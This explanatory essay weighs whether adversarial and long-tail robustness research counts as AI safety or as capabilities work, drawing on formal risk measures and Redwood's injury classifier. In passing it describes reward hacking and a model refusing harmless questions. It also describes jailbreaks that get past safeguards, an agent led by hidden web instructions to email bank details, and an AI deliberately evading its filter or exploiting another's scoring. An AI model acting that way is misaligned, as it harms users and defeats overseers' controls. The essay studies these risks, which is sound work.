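# Is Adversarial and Long-Tail Robustness Safety Research or Capabilities Research?

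## What robustness research is and why its label is disputed

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system keeps a desired property, such as accuracy or refusal to help with a crime, when its inputs or surroundings become unusual or hostile. Several research agendas count robustness as a main branch of AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. Critics reply that most robustness work makes AI products better and easier to sell, and that it belongs with ordinary development.

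Suppose a car's vision model misses stop signs that are partly hidden by branches, and its developers improve it until it recognizes them. One researcher calls this a safety result, because a missed stop sign can kill someone. Another calls it product development, because the manufacturer would have paid for the improvement anyway in order to sell the car, and the improvement will put the car on more roads sooner. The two may agree about everything the model does, but they disagree about what "safety" should cover, and perhaps about what would have happened without the research. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes the partly hidden stop sign among many examples of where current systems break down.

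### Basic terms

A machine learning system gets its behavior from data. According to an introductory brief from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, a learning algorithm adjusts a statistical model as it receives more examples of inputs and their matching outputs. The training distribution is the overall pattern in those examples, meaning which inputs occur, how often, and with which outputs. Distribution shift is a difference between that pattern and the data the system receives in use. Some shifts do little harm. In CSET's example, a model that learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures will probably manage similar pictures in color, but it will not recognize a fish if it never saw one in training.

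Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, included distribution shift in an early list of five practical safety problems. They gave the example of an imaginary cleaning robot that might try to wash the first office pet it meets with soap. They worried most about errors that come without warning. For example, a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet often reports high confidence. They therefore wanted a system under shift to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

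In symbols, distribution shift means that

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x, y)$$

where $x$ is an input and $y$ is the correct output for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilizational catastrophe, uses this form and attaches a warning to it: the inputs can look just as they did before while the right answers have changed. A bank's fraud detector might see the same kinds of payment as last year, after criminals have taken up a pattern that used to be innocent.

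In the other case, called covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. Amodei and colleagues describe a remedy in which engineers weight each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, the ratio of how common such an input is in use to how common it was in training. Engineers then use the weighted examples to estimate how well the model will do in its new setting. The estimate is too noisy to be of much use unless the two distributions are close together, and nobody can test the assumption that the right answers have stayed the same.

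An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model fail. Much of the research concerns the small-perturbation attack, in which the attacker may change the input only slightly. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x + \delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon$$

The $p$-norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ caps it. With $p = \infty$, the cap applies to each pixel of an image separately, so a person comparing the two pictures may see no difference. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) shows an image that a neural network misclassifies with high confidence after a small perturbation. But real attackers have no reason to accept such a cap. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that malware needs to get past the detector,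 which doesn't require it to resemble any harmless program.

With language models, the usual concern is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is any component or trained behavior meant to prevent harm, such as an input filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites a competition in which attackers found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production. It also says that attackers can still consistently get around the safeguards of leading models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes.

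General capabilities are abilities, such as reasoning and prediction, that raise performance on most tasks. Much of the dispute is about whether robustness research mainly improves these abilities.

### Deliberate attacks and rare events

Robustness research has two parts. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that a person or an optimization process has chosen because they make the system fail. Long-tail robustness concerns situations that nobody arranged and that are individually rare, but so numerous that a widely used system keeps encountering them. For example, stop signs can be tilted or displayed on an LED panel, and a driver should ignore some of them, such as a sign on somebody's shirt or on the side of a bus.

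Hendrycks and colleagues group these odd road scenes with black swans, which are extreme, high-impact events beyond what past experience suggested. The two need different methods. Engineers can collect more pictures of strange stop signs, but for a kind of crisis that has never happened, they have to simulate it or train the system to adapt.

Long-tail and adversarial robustness differ most in how a failure comes about. If one input in ten million breaks a system, that input will seldom come up by chance, but an attacker who has found it can use it every day. An appendix to the 2021 agenda, which matches research problems with kinds of hazard, also mostly separates the two. It links long-tail robustness to unknown unknowns, long-tail events and hazards that emerge only as a system grows, and adversarial robustness to adversaries and deception. It links both to known unknowns, the dangers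 that people have identified but do not fully understand.

Adversarial and long-tail failures also share a cause. A model has learned from a limited sample and then meets something the sample did not prepare it for. CSET warns that such an input can look ordinary to a person and still be far from anything the model has learned to handle. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that methods might carry over too. Building a system to withstand the worst conditions an adversary can create may also help it withstand the worst that chance produces. Long-tail work could help against attacks, since an adversary could wait for an unusual event and strike then. The researchers offer both ideas as possibilities, without an experiment to show how much work on one problem helps with the other.

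### Where the 2021 agenda puts robustness

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, written by four people at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, defines safety research by its aim of making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. It divides the field into four areas. Robustness means resilience to adversaries, unusual situations and black swans. Monitoring means detecting malicious use, checking predictions and discovering unexpected functions inside a model. Alignment means building models that represent and safely pursue human values that are hard to specify. Systemic safety means using machine learning to counter wider threats to how people handle these systems, such as cyberattacks.

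A footnote explains the division with the example of a wet floor. The risk from a hazard depends on how common the hazard is, how exposed people are to it, and how badly it hurts them. A warning sign reduces exposure, which corresponds to monitoring. A fan dries the floor, which corresponds to systemic safety. Robustness corresponds to the physical condition of the person who slips, since a young adult is less vulnerable to a fall than an elderly one. In this scheme, robustness research makes the system better able to withstand a hazard without removing it, while alignment makes the system itself less of a hazard.

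*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had grouped the problems differently. Amodei and colleagues listed five: distribution shift, harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score), oversight that requires too many resources to apply often, and dangerous exploration during learning. They left out deliberate attackers because the paper was about accidents. They sorted the five by where things go wrong, and placed distribution shift among the failures that can happen even when the designer has specified the right objective, because the system's data or model was inadequate. Ten years later, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same distinction, noting that a system may be pursuing the intended task and still fail to carry its learned behavior over to new conditions.

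Adversarial robustness was already widely studied in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it the lowest of three marks for neglect, meaning it was among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, though they thought unforeseen kinds of attack had received much less study. They gave black swans and tail risks the middle mark. They were writing for academics, and Pragmatic AI Safety, a later series of posts by Hendrycks and a co-author, explained that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The series therefore covered many of the same areas again with that risk in view. A reader who cares mainly about human extinction will find only part of the case for robustness in the 2021 paper.

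### The two positions

Safety and robustness are different properties. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, treats safety as not causing harm and robustness as remaining reliable under poor conditions. On this view, robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient. This doesn't settle whether robustness research is safety research, because many things are necessary for a safe system and people do not call work on all of them safety research.

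Those who count robustness as safety research begin with how deployed systems fail. A research plan titled *generalization and caution agenda* argues that developers would hardly have deployed a system that did bad things in training, so if it does bad things afterwards, the likely cause is a difference between the two environments, though the plan allows for exceptions. On this view, mainstream research will not solve the problem as a by-product. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says that mainstream AI improves average performance, while alignment has to limit how bad the worst case can be. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR.AI, points to game-playing systems that are superhuman and still highly vulnerable to attack, as evidence against an old assumption among safety researchers that adversarial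 robustness would come naturally as systems grew more capable. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust, but see little incentive for them to prepare for events outside anyone's experience.

People who count robustness research as capabilities research or product development point first to how its results will be used. A model that handles more situations correctly seems more capable, and companies need that reliability before they can sell it. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored research areas by how much they help to prevent AI from posing risks at least as bad as human extinction, and gave robustness to distribution shift 1 out of 10. Critch argued that companies will mostly use progress in this area to deploy more AI more quickly, and that its researchers seldom think at length about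 society, so they tend to miss the consequences of the technology they are helping to build. Critch also expected the area to get plenty of effort, because technology companies cannot release products that fail when conditions change. The score was for robustness to changing environments, which is closer to long-tail robustness than to adversarial robustness.

### What depends on the label

One reason the label matters is funding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* offers a list of priorities meant to inform research funding, and says that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. A robustness grant narrows or widens that gap depending on whether the work is safety or capabilities research. The list includes adversarial robustness and methods for testing whether systems stay trustworthy in black swan events. It covers only general-purpose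 AI, not narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so it includes a better defense against jailbreaks but not the improved stop-sign model. Both sides of the dispute could cite what the paper says about AI agents, which is that reliability and security concerns are leading bottlenecks to adoption, and that progress on them enables innovation as much as it protects people.

People who want to reduce the risks of AI face the same question when they decide whether a job making vision models more reliable would help. Hendrycks and colleagues advise researchers to weigh how important, neglected and tractable a problem is, and add that newcomers may do more good on a popular problem that is ready to be worked on than on one where everyone is stuck on conceptual questions. Critch rated robustness to distribution shift 4 out of 10 for its educational value to people who think about extreme risks,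 somewhat higher than for its contribution to reducing those risks.

The label also affects what companies can advertise as safety. A developer with ten people working on alignment and monitoring, and forty making its AI agents fail less often, could claim either ten or fifty safety researchers, and neither figure would be false until somebody settles what "safety" covers. Counting all fifty would obscure how much of the work the company would have paid for anyway. But counting only ten may leave out the engineers who stop an agent from obeying hostile instructions hidden in a web page, and a customer whose agent had just emailed her bank details to a stranger would expect their work to count as safety.

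## What makes research count as safety research

People in this dispute use at least five tests for what counts as safety research: what the researcher is trying to do, whether the work reduces harm, whether it improves safety more than general capabilities, whether the problem will outlast better models, and whether someone would have done the work anyway. A project can easily pass one test and fail another, so the same company might employ ten safety researchers by one test and fifty by another.

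### Broad and narrow definitions of safety

Each test also depends on what "safety" means. Critch defines AI safety broadly, as getting AI systems to avoid risks, and says that it covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligent machines. Existential safety is the special case in which the risk is at least as bad as human extinction. Critch warns against treating the two terms as synonyms, partly because existential safety deserves attention separate from car safety. Critch's score of 1 out of 10 for robustness to distribution shift applies only to existential safety. The work still counts as AI safety under Critch's broad definition, so anyone who cites the score to argue that it doesn't must also defend limiting "safety" to existential safety.

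In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that puts research on bias, privacy and misinformation in the same field as research on extinction. They call the main narrow view the Catastrophic Conception, and they cite the 2021 agenda as an instance of it because it emphasizes long-term and long-tail risks. One of their arguments against this view is that work on adversarial robustness applies to present systems as much as to future ones and has no deep link to catastrophe, so defining the field by catastrophe would exclude some of its central research.

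### The researcher's aim

Harding and Kirk-Giannini count a project as AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They consider the objection that this definition is too broad, and reply that it excludes plenty of work, such as research on whether an AI system's power over people is legitimate, or on how AI could help people flourish. But all their examples come from ethics and politics. They don't say whether ordinary product engineering, the hard case for robustness, counts as safety.

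Two engineers could write the same code to improve a car's vision in fog, one to prevent crashes and the other to help his employer sell cars in foggy places. Under the aim test, only the first would be doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini notice a similar problem with the Catastrophic Conception: two papers could report nearly the same experiments, and only the one whose authors mentioned future systems would qualify. Their own definition has this problem too. Stated aims can also be incomplete, as the 2021 agenda's were about extinction.

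They defend the definition by arguing that a research community that ranked projects by how much harm each could be expected to prevent would do more good than one that favored catastrophic risks or engineering methods. That may well be right, but it seems to be a reason to judge research by its effects rather than its aims.

### Whether the work reduces harm

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how to divide computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, distinguishes the two kinds of research by their effects. Capability research produces more powerful AI systems and better ways of building them, while safety research lowers the chance that those systems do damage. In the paper's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces every later hazard, whatever the researchers intended.

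Stronger models can also be less likely to cause harm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) points out that a more intelligent model can more easily avoid failures, but can also more easily act destructively or serve a malicious user. If any reduction in harm is enough to make research count as safety research, then building a larger vision model that helps self-driving cars hit fewer pedestrians counts, and so does much ordinary capabilities research.

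A harm test also has to specify whether it means harm per use or total harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 99.99 percent is four nines and 99.999 percent is five. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. But if a carmaker adds one nine and then puts twenty times as many cars on the road, the total number of failures doubles. The research has made each trip safer, and whether it has made the world safer depends on how much of the extra driving would have happened without it, and on how dangerous the alternatives were.

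### Whether safety improves more than general capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a stricter standard, that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. They compare a starting model, A, with two others. Model B does better on a safety measure with no change in general capabilities, and model C does better on both. Model B is clearly a safety improvement. Model C may be safer only because it is more capable, and its added capabilities could do harm elsewhere. They use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that is a by-product of safety research.

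Write $\Delta S$ for a method's gain on the safety measure, $\Delta C$ for its gain in general capabilities, and $\beta$ for how much the safety measure usually rises with each unit of general capabilities. One way to express the standard is that a method passes if

$$\Delta S > \beta \, \Delta C$$

More cautious researchers can also require $\Delta C$ to be close to zero. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both gains. For example, accuracy under attack can measure safety, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, can measure capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction without the measurements, and covers only research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful".

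The result depends on what counts as a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika's list includes prediction, classification and estimating the state of the world; reasoning, planning, research and making sequences of decisions; helpfulness, informativeness and carrying out clear instructions; efficiency, scalability, data compression and self-supervised learning; and recursive self-improvement and internet access. This breadth helps critics of robustness research, since a vision model that recognizes more objects is better at classification.

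Adversarial robustness still passed their test. They filled in a questionnaire for a well-known paper on adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to make it fail. They judged that the method improves the balance between safety and capabilities because it makes models harder to attack while making them less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train. They also noted that most image classifiers in use do without adversarial training because of these drawbacks. The loss of accuracy therefore helps the method pass the test, but it also discourages developers from using the method, which limits how much harm it prevents.

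Hendrycks has accepted that a research area can stop counting as safety research. In an online discussion, Hendrycks argued that if adversarial robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, capabilities researchers would flood into it, and safety researchers should move to other problems. On this view, whether robustness counts as safety research depends on measured results, such as its effect on ImageNet accuracy.

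One critic replied that unreliability keeps AI out of many applications, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice makes AI products more valuable. Hendrycks answered that commercial value differs from general capability, and that general capability influences AI development more and is easier to measure. This is a fair defense of the test as he defines it, but it will not satisfy someone whose main worry is that companies are deploying AI too quickly, because a reliable product can spread quickly without being more intelligent.

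Others doubt that safety and capabilities can be cleanly separated. *Alignment and capabilities*, a forum post, uses the common definition of alignment as getting a system to do what its user intends. It notes that people intend chess programs to win, so a program that wins more often is both better aligned and more capable. Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are mainly useful for describing AI systems, and that using them to categorize research causes confusion. A single robustness project can change both a system's alignment and its capabilities.

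### Whether the problem outlasts better models

In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues also limit their focus to cases where they expect greater capabilities to make systems less safe, or where a problem is likely to become harder during the decade for some other reason. If the next generation of models will solve a problem simply by being more capable, that problem doesn't need a separate safety effort.

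They give an example of each kind. Language models at the time produced more misconceptions as they grew larger, so capabilities progress was making that problem worse. Long-tail robustness could become harder because the world around the models is changing. The researchers expected future systems to work in larger, more connected environments, with more feedback loops and therefore more extreme events.

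This test depends on forecasting which problems will last, and the forecast may be wrong. Even if a problem does last, today's solutions to it may stop working. Ngo considers it an open question how much methods for finding and fixing the worst behavior of current models will help with more capable ones. The test also leaves out harm that could be prevented before better models arrive. If better models would solve recognition in fog by 2032, a researcher who solved it in 2027 could still prevent five years of crashes, and most people would call that a contribution to safety.

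### Whether the work would happen anyway

Critics who say that industry will pay for robustness are applying a counterfactual test, under which research counts as safety research only if it would have happened much later or not at all without people who care about safety. Critch put numbers on this, rating robustness to distribution shift at 5 for 2015 and 3 for 2020, and predicting 1 for 2030, on a scale where 10 is most neglected. The ratings describe how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, regardless of how much excitement the topic attracts.

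But Critch scored neglect separately from helpfulness, and Hendrycks and Mazeika use neglect, importance and tractability only to rank problems they have already classed as safety problems. They give adversarial robustness their highest mark for importance and, as in the 2021 agenda, the lowest for neglect, so they think it belongs firmly in the field but that an additional researcher might do more good elsewhere.

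Asking whether companies would do the work anyway seems more useful for deciding what to fund than for deciding what counts as safety research. If neglect decided the label, alignment research would stop being safety research once companies funded all of it, even if the research itself stayed the same. The test is also hard to apply, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without its safety researchers. It is still a good guide for donors, who have every reason to avoid paying for work that a carmaker was about to do.

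### Safety or security

Some researchers would place adversarial robustness in neither safety nor capabilities. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) divide the risks of AI by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. They define security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks, so that its data stay confidential and it keeps working as it should.

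They use a message sent over a noisy line to explain how protecting against accidents differs from protecting against attackers. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which lets the recipient detect accidental damage. A checksum does not reveal tampering by an attacker, who can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum to match. To make tampering detectable, the sender needs a code based on a secret key. The two kinds of protection therefore call for different tools and often different experts.

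Lin and colleagues classify robustness to natural changes as safety and adversarial robustness as security. Under this division, a self-driving car has a safety problem if its sensors can't detect the road in a sudden downpour, and a security problem if a hacker can mislead it with a false GPS signal. Hendrycks and Mazeika instead name AI security as one of three areas that could make up a large share of safety research.

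Intent is a workable basis for assigning experts, but it can put the same piece of engineering in two fields. Lin and colleagues list content filters as a safety tool and defense against jailbreaks as a security task, so a filter would change fields once its developers started to harden it. Some adversaries also have no intent in the ordinary sense. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry that an AI system trained to score well with another could find flaws in the other's scoring, with no malicious person involved. Calling adversarial robustness "security" also doesn't make it capabilities research. Lin and colleagues say that a system's ethical constraints are worthless if an attacker can get around them.

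### Two examples under the five tests

Two example projects are improving how well a car recognizes objects in fog and building a filter to stop a language model from giving advice on weapons, even to people who try hard to extract it. The answers below are judgments, and some could change with the details.

| Test | Better object recognition in fog | Filter against extracting weapons advice |
|---|---|---|
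| Is the aim to reduce harm? | Depends on the team: yes if it wants fewer crashes, no if it wants more sales | Yes, in most cases |
| Does it reduce harm? | Yes per trip; the total depends on how much more people use the cars | Yes, unless users can easily get the same advice elsewhere |
| Does safety gain more than general capabilities? | No if the gain comes from a stronger vision model; perhaps if it comes from training specific to fog | Yes, since the filter adds no general ability |
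| Will the problem outlast better models? | Probably not, as better vision and sensors should reduce it | Probably, since stronger models may have more dangerous knowledge to give away |
| Would it not have happened anyway? | No, since carmakers need it to sell their product | Partly: companies want to avoid scandal, but have less reason to stop a patient expert |

The filter does well on nearly every test, although Lin and colleagues would classify hardening it as security. Recognition in fog passes the harm test, at least for each trip, and can pass the aim test, but it probably fails the last two. The balance between safety and capabilities depends on the method, so two teams working on recognition in fog could get different labels.

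Someone who defines safety broadly and asks only about harm will count both projects as safety research. Someone who wants to spend scarce safety money where companies won't will count the filter project, perhaps with some hesitation, and leave the fog project to carmakers. The two could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether the fog project is safety research.

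## Worst-case and average-case performance as the dividing line

Another way to classify research is by whether it improves average or worst-case performance. On this proposal, capabilities research improves the average case and safety research improves the worst case. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* contrasts mainstream AI with alignment in roughly these terms. Robustness research would then count as safety research almost automatically, because it concerns how systems perform under bad conditions.

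The proposal would also exclude work that most people in the field call safety research. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) point out that most AI safety experiments have aimed at good average performance in settings where no single action is catastrophic, for example by training a system on people's rankings of its behavior. Their own work at the research organization Redwood Research aimed to avoid even one catastrophic failure while a system is in use.

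### Three measures of risk

Developers usually train a model $f$ to make its average risk as low as possible:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$, $\ell$ is the loss (penalty) for each answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $P$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average risk is the error rate.

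Adversarial risk adds an attacker who may change each input before it reaches the model. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, build the attacker into the formula:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(f(x + \delta), y)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as every change $\delta$ below a certain size. For each input, the attacker picks the change with the highest loss, and the formula averages those losses. Adversarial training tries to reduce this average. The attacker can alter inputs but can't choose which ones arrive, so the measure is still partly an average.

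The third measure divides the inputs into groups and looks only at the group where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as

$$R_{\text{group}}(f) = \max_{g \in G} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

where $G$ is the set of groups and $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs within group $g$. Worst-group risk can never be lower than average risk, because the average over all groups cannot exceed the highest of them. Adversarial risk cannot be lower either, as long as the attacker is free to leave an input unchanged.

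Worst-group and average performance can differ widely. Sagawa and colleagues pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. An ordinarily trained model classified 97.3 percent of the test images correctly, but only 60.0 percent in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They then trained a model to do well on the worst group, with a strong penalty that stopped it from fitting its training examples perfectly. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 percent, while average accuracy fell slightly to 96.6 percent. This supports the proposed dividing line, since the method greatly improved the worst case without improving the average.

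However, a "worst case" is always the worst of some set of cases that somebody has to choose, and the researchers had to know in advance which groups to protect. They could instead have asked for good performance under every distribution within some distance of the training data, but they warn that this can make models overly pessimistic by training them for implausible conditions.

### An example with two models

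Suppose a company is choosing between two filters for fraudulent email, and its email falls into 200 equally common groups. Model A misclassifies 1 percent of messages, spread evenly over the groups. Model B misclassifies only 0.5 percent, but its errors are all in one group, messages written in Welsh, and it misclassifies every message in that group.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
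| Average error rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Error rate in the worst group | 1% | 100% |
| Error rate when an attacker chooses the group | 1% | 100% |

Under the proposed line, replacing A with B is a capabilities improvement, and replacing B with A is a safety improvement, even though it doubles the number of errors. That seems backwards if nobody is attacking and every error does the same harm, because B does half as much harm as A overall, though Welsh speakers may be worse off with B. Once criminals discover that writing in Welsh gets past B, it offers no protection against them.

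Model A is not safe from a patient attacker either. If each fraudulent message has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 percent. After 459 messages, it is 99 percent. If a message that worked once will work again, the attacker can then send it to everyone. Spreading the errors evenly lengthens the attacker's search, which may stop a casual criminal but not a determined one.

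### Errors in random noise and deliberate attacks

Average-case and worst-case errors may share a cause, which would make the line harder to defend. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) argues that small adversarial changes to images exploit the same weakness that makes a model fail on randomly corrupted images.

Take an image that a model classifies correctly and add random noise to every pixel value, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the model's decision boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong, is flat. The noise causes an error only if it pushes the image across the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a normal random variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the boundary is at distance $d$, the error rate is therefore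 $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Ford and colleagues consider a model that errs on 1 percent of noisy images when $\sigma = 0.1$. The nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. For a small color image with 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy version is about 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far away. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, almost all of them harmless, while an attacker can put the whole change into the one direction that causes an error.

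The formula also shows how little an attacker loses when a model becomes more reliable in noise. With $\sigma$ still at 0.1, the distances are:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate from 1 percent to one in a million removes 9,999 of every 10,000 chance errors but only about doubles how far an attacker has to change an input to cause an error.

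Real neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested several image classifiers and found that most images lay close to the predicted line. They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy versions of an image, with $\mu$ below one half, then the median distance from those noisy versions to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. The distance equals this limit when the boundary is flat and is smaller when the errors are scattered in small patches. A model can therefore push errors beyond this limit only by lowering its error rate in noise.

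Adversarial training made models better at handling noise, and training on noisy images made them moderately harder to attack. But one adversarially trained model for handwritten digits resisted small attacks without getting any better at handling noise. On photographs with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained model was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary one.

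This evidence partly undermines and partly supports the proposed line. Reducing a model's average error under random corruptions also improves its worst-case performance, so the same project can fall on both sides. But the worst-case improvement is so small that ordinary reliability work should not be expected to defeat an attacker. Ford and colleagues conclude that a model has to be perfect under random corruption before it can be robust in the worst case. They also measure average error on noisy images instead of the usual clean ones, and a model can improve on noisy images while getting worse on clean ones.

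### A million uses

An average also turns into something close to a worst case when people use a system often enough. Critch imagines an operation involving AI that happens a million times, where no instance may lead to some terrible outcome such as human extinction. If $p$ is the probability that each operation is safe, and the operations are independent, then the probability that all of them are safe is $p^{1{,}000{,}000}$. To be just 55 percent sure of that, people need

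$$p = 0.55^{1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9999994$$

or about 99.99994 percent confidence in each operation, which is slightly more than six nines. To be 99 percent sure, they would need eight.

At this scale, preventing catastrophe depends on the average failure rate, so work that adds a nine of reliability looks like safety research even though it improves an average. Critch made the calculation when discussing the theory of agents and their decisions, but connected it to robustness in a note. If an operation was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting, and the setting is changing, how can anyone know that it will be safe a million times? Critch describes this as a question about distribution shift and gives it as the main reason for finding that research area educational.

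Even without distribution shift, a thousand safe trials rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Longer testing helps, but it can still miss rare failures. If the true rate is one in a million, a test of 100,000 cases has about a 90 percent chance of finding none.

Giving catastrophes a huge penalty in the average also does not help much, because a sample may not contain these rare failures. Ziegler and colleagues mention that, in principle, a very low score for catastrophic outputs would combine average quality and avoiding catastrophes into one performance measure. With the right penalties, a system that did best on average would also avoid catastrophes. They kept the two goals separate so that they could use ordinary methods to improve average quality and other methods to search for rare failures.

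### Redwood's injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues tried to reach very high reliability on a deliberately simple task. A language model received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth without introducing a new injury or making an existing one worse. The researchers left this model unchanged and trained a separate classifier to judge whether each proposed sentence was safe. The system generated new sentences until the classifier accepted one.

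The researchers began with 166,210 human-labeled examples. Contractors then tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss, and produced 1,492 examples. A language model paraphrased these into another 12,514, and contractors wrote 4,904 more using software that suggested wording changes. The researchers trained four classifiers, each with one more source of examples than the last, and removed ordinary examples so that every classifier had the same amount of data.

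For the average case, they drew about 100,000 random examples, of which 2.4 percent contained an injury. Filtering with the first classifier, which had no adversarial training, reduced the rate to about 0.003 percent. Most of this gain came from a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected roughly a third of the proposed sentences, including many harmless ones, but the system could draw another each time, so the quality of the stories hardly dropped. The final classifier reached about 0.002 percent, but each classifier had missed only two or three of the 2,447 injuries in the test, too few to show whether the difference was real.

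To measure worst-case performance, the contractors attacked all four classifiers without knowing which one they were facing. They took about twice as long per successful attack on the final classifier as on the first. Adversarial training had therefore made attacks harder with no measurable effect on random failures. Under the proposed dividing line, this is the result one would expect from safety research.

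Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later reported that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that the first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting software, one researcher found a sentence that the classifier rated as almost certainly safe, in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The team suspected that the final classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of its attackers and had not become more robust in general. They did not take the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because their own choices could explain the poor result. For instance, most of the contractors' examples were borderline injuries, so the classifier had little practice with blatant ones.

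The software had let the researcher write text that the story model would almost never have produced. Ziegler and colleagues justified this kind of test by arguing that a future AI system might deliberately try to get past its filter. Someone who only wanted cleaner fan fiction could ignore the exploding-eyes example and accept about one failure in 30,000.

Redwood Research also came to think it had chosen the wrong kind of task. The classifier often failed because it did not recognize that a passage described an injury. That is a lack of ability, and it could affect even a model that was "trying its best". A much larger model would probably have scored better without teaching the team much about alignment. For future projects, the team wanted tasks where causing a catastrophe takes skill, so that a model can avoid one by not taking the actions that cause it. This is a serious problem for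 using worst-case performance to separate safety research from capabilities research, because the project aimed at the worst case throughout and ordinary capabilities progress was still one obvious way to improve its results.

### Consistency in recent models

Newer benchmarks measure whether a model gets the right answer every time, a standard between average accuracy and resistance to attack. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of one original and three close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 out of 16.

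The five best models gave correct answers 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent on the stricter measure, which also widened small gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on whole families. Refusals of harmless questions accounted for 4.4 points of Opus's shortfall, so an overly cautious safeguard counted against its reliability.

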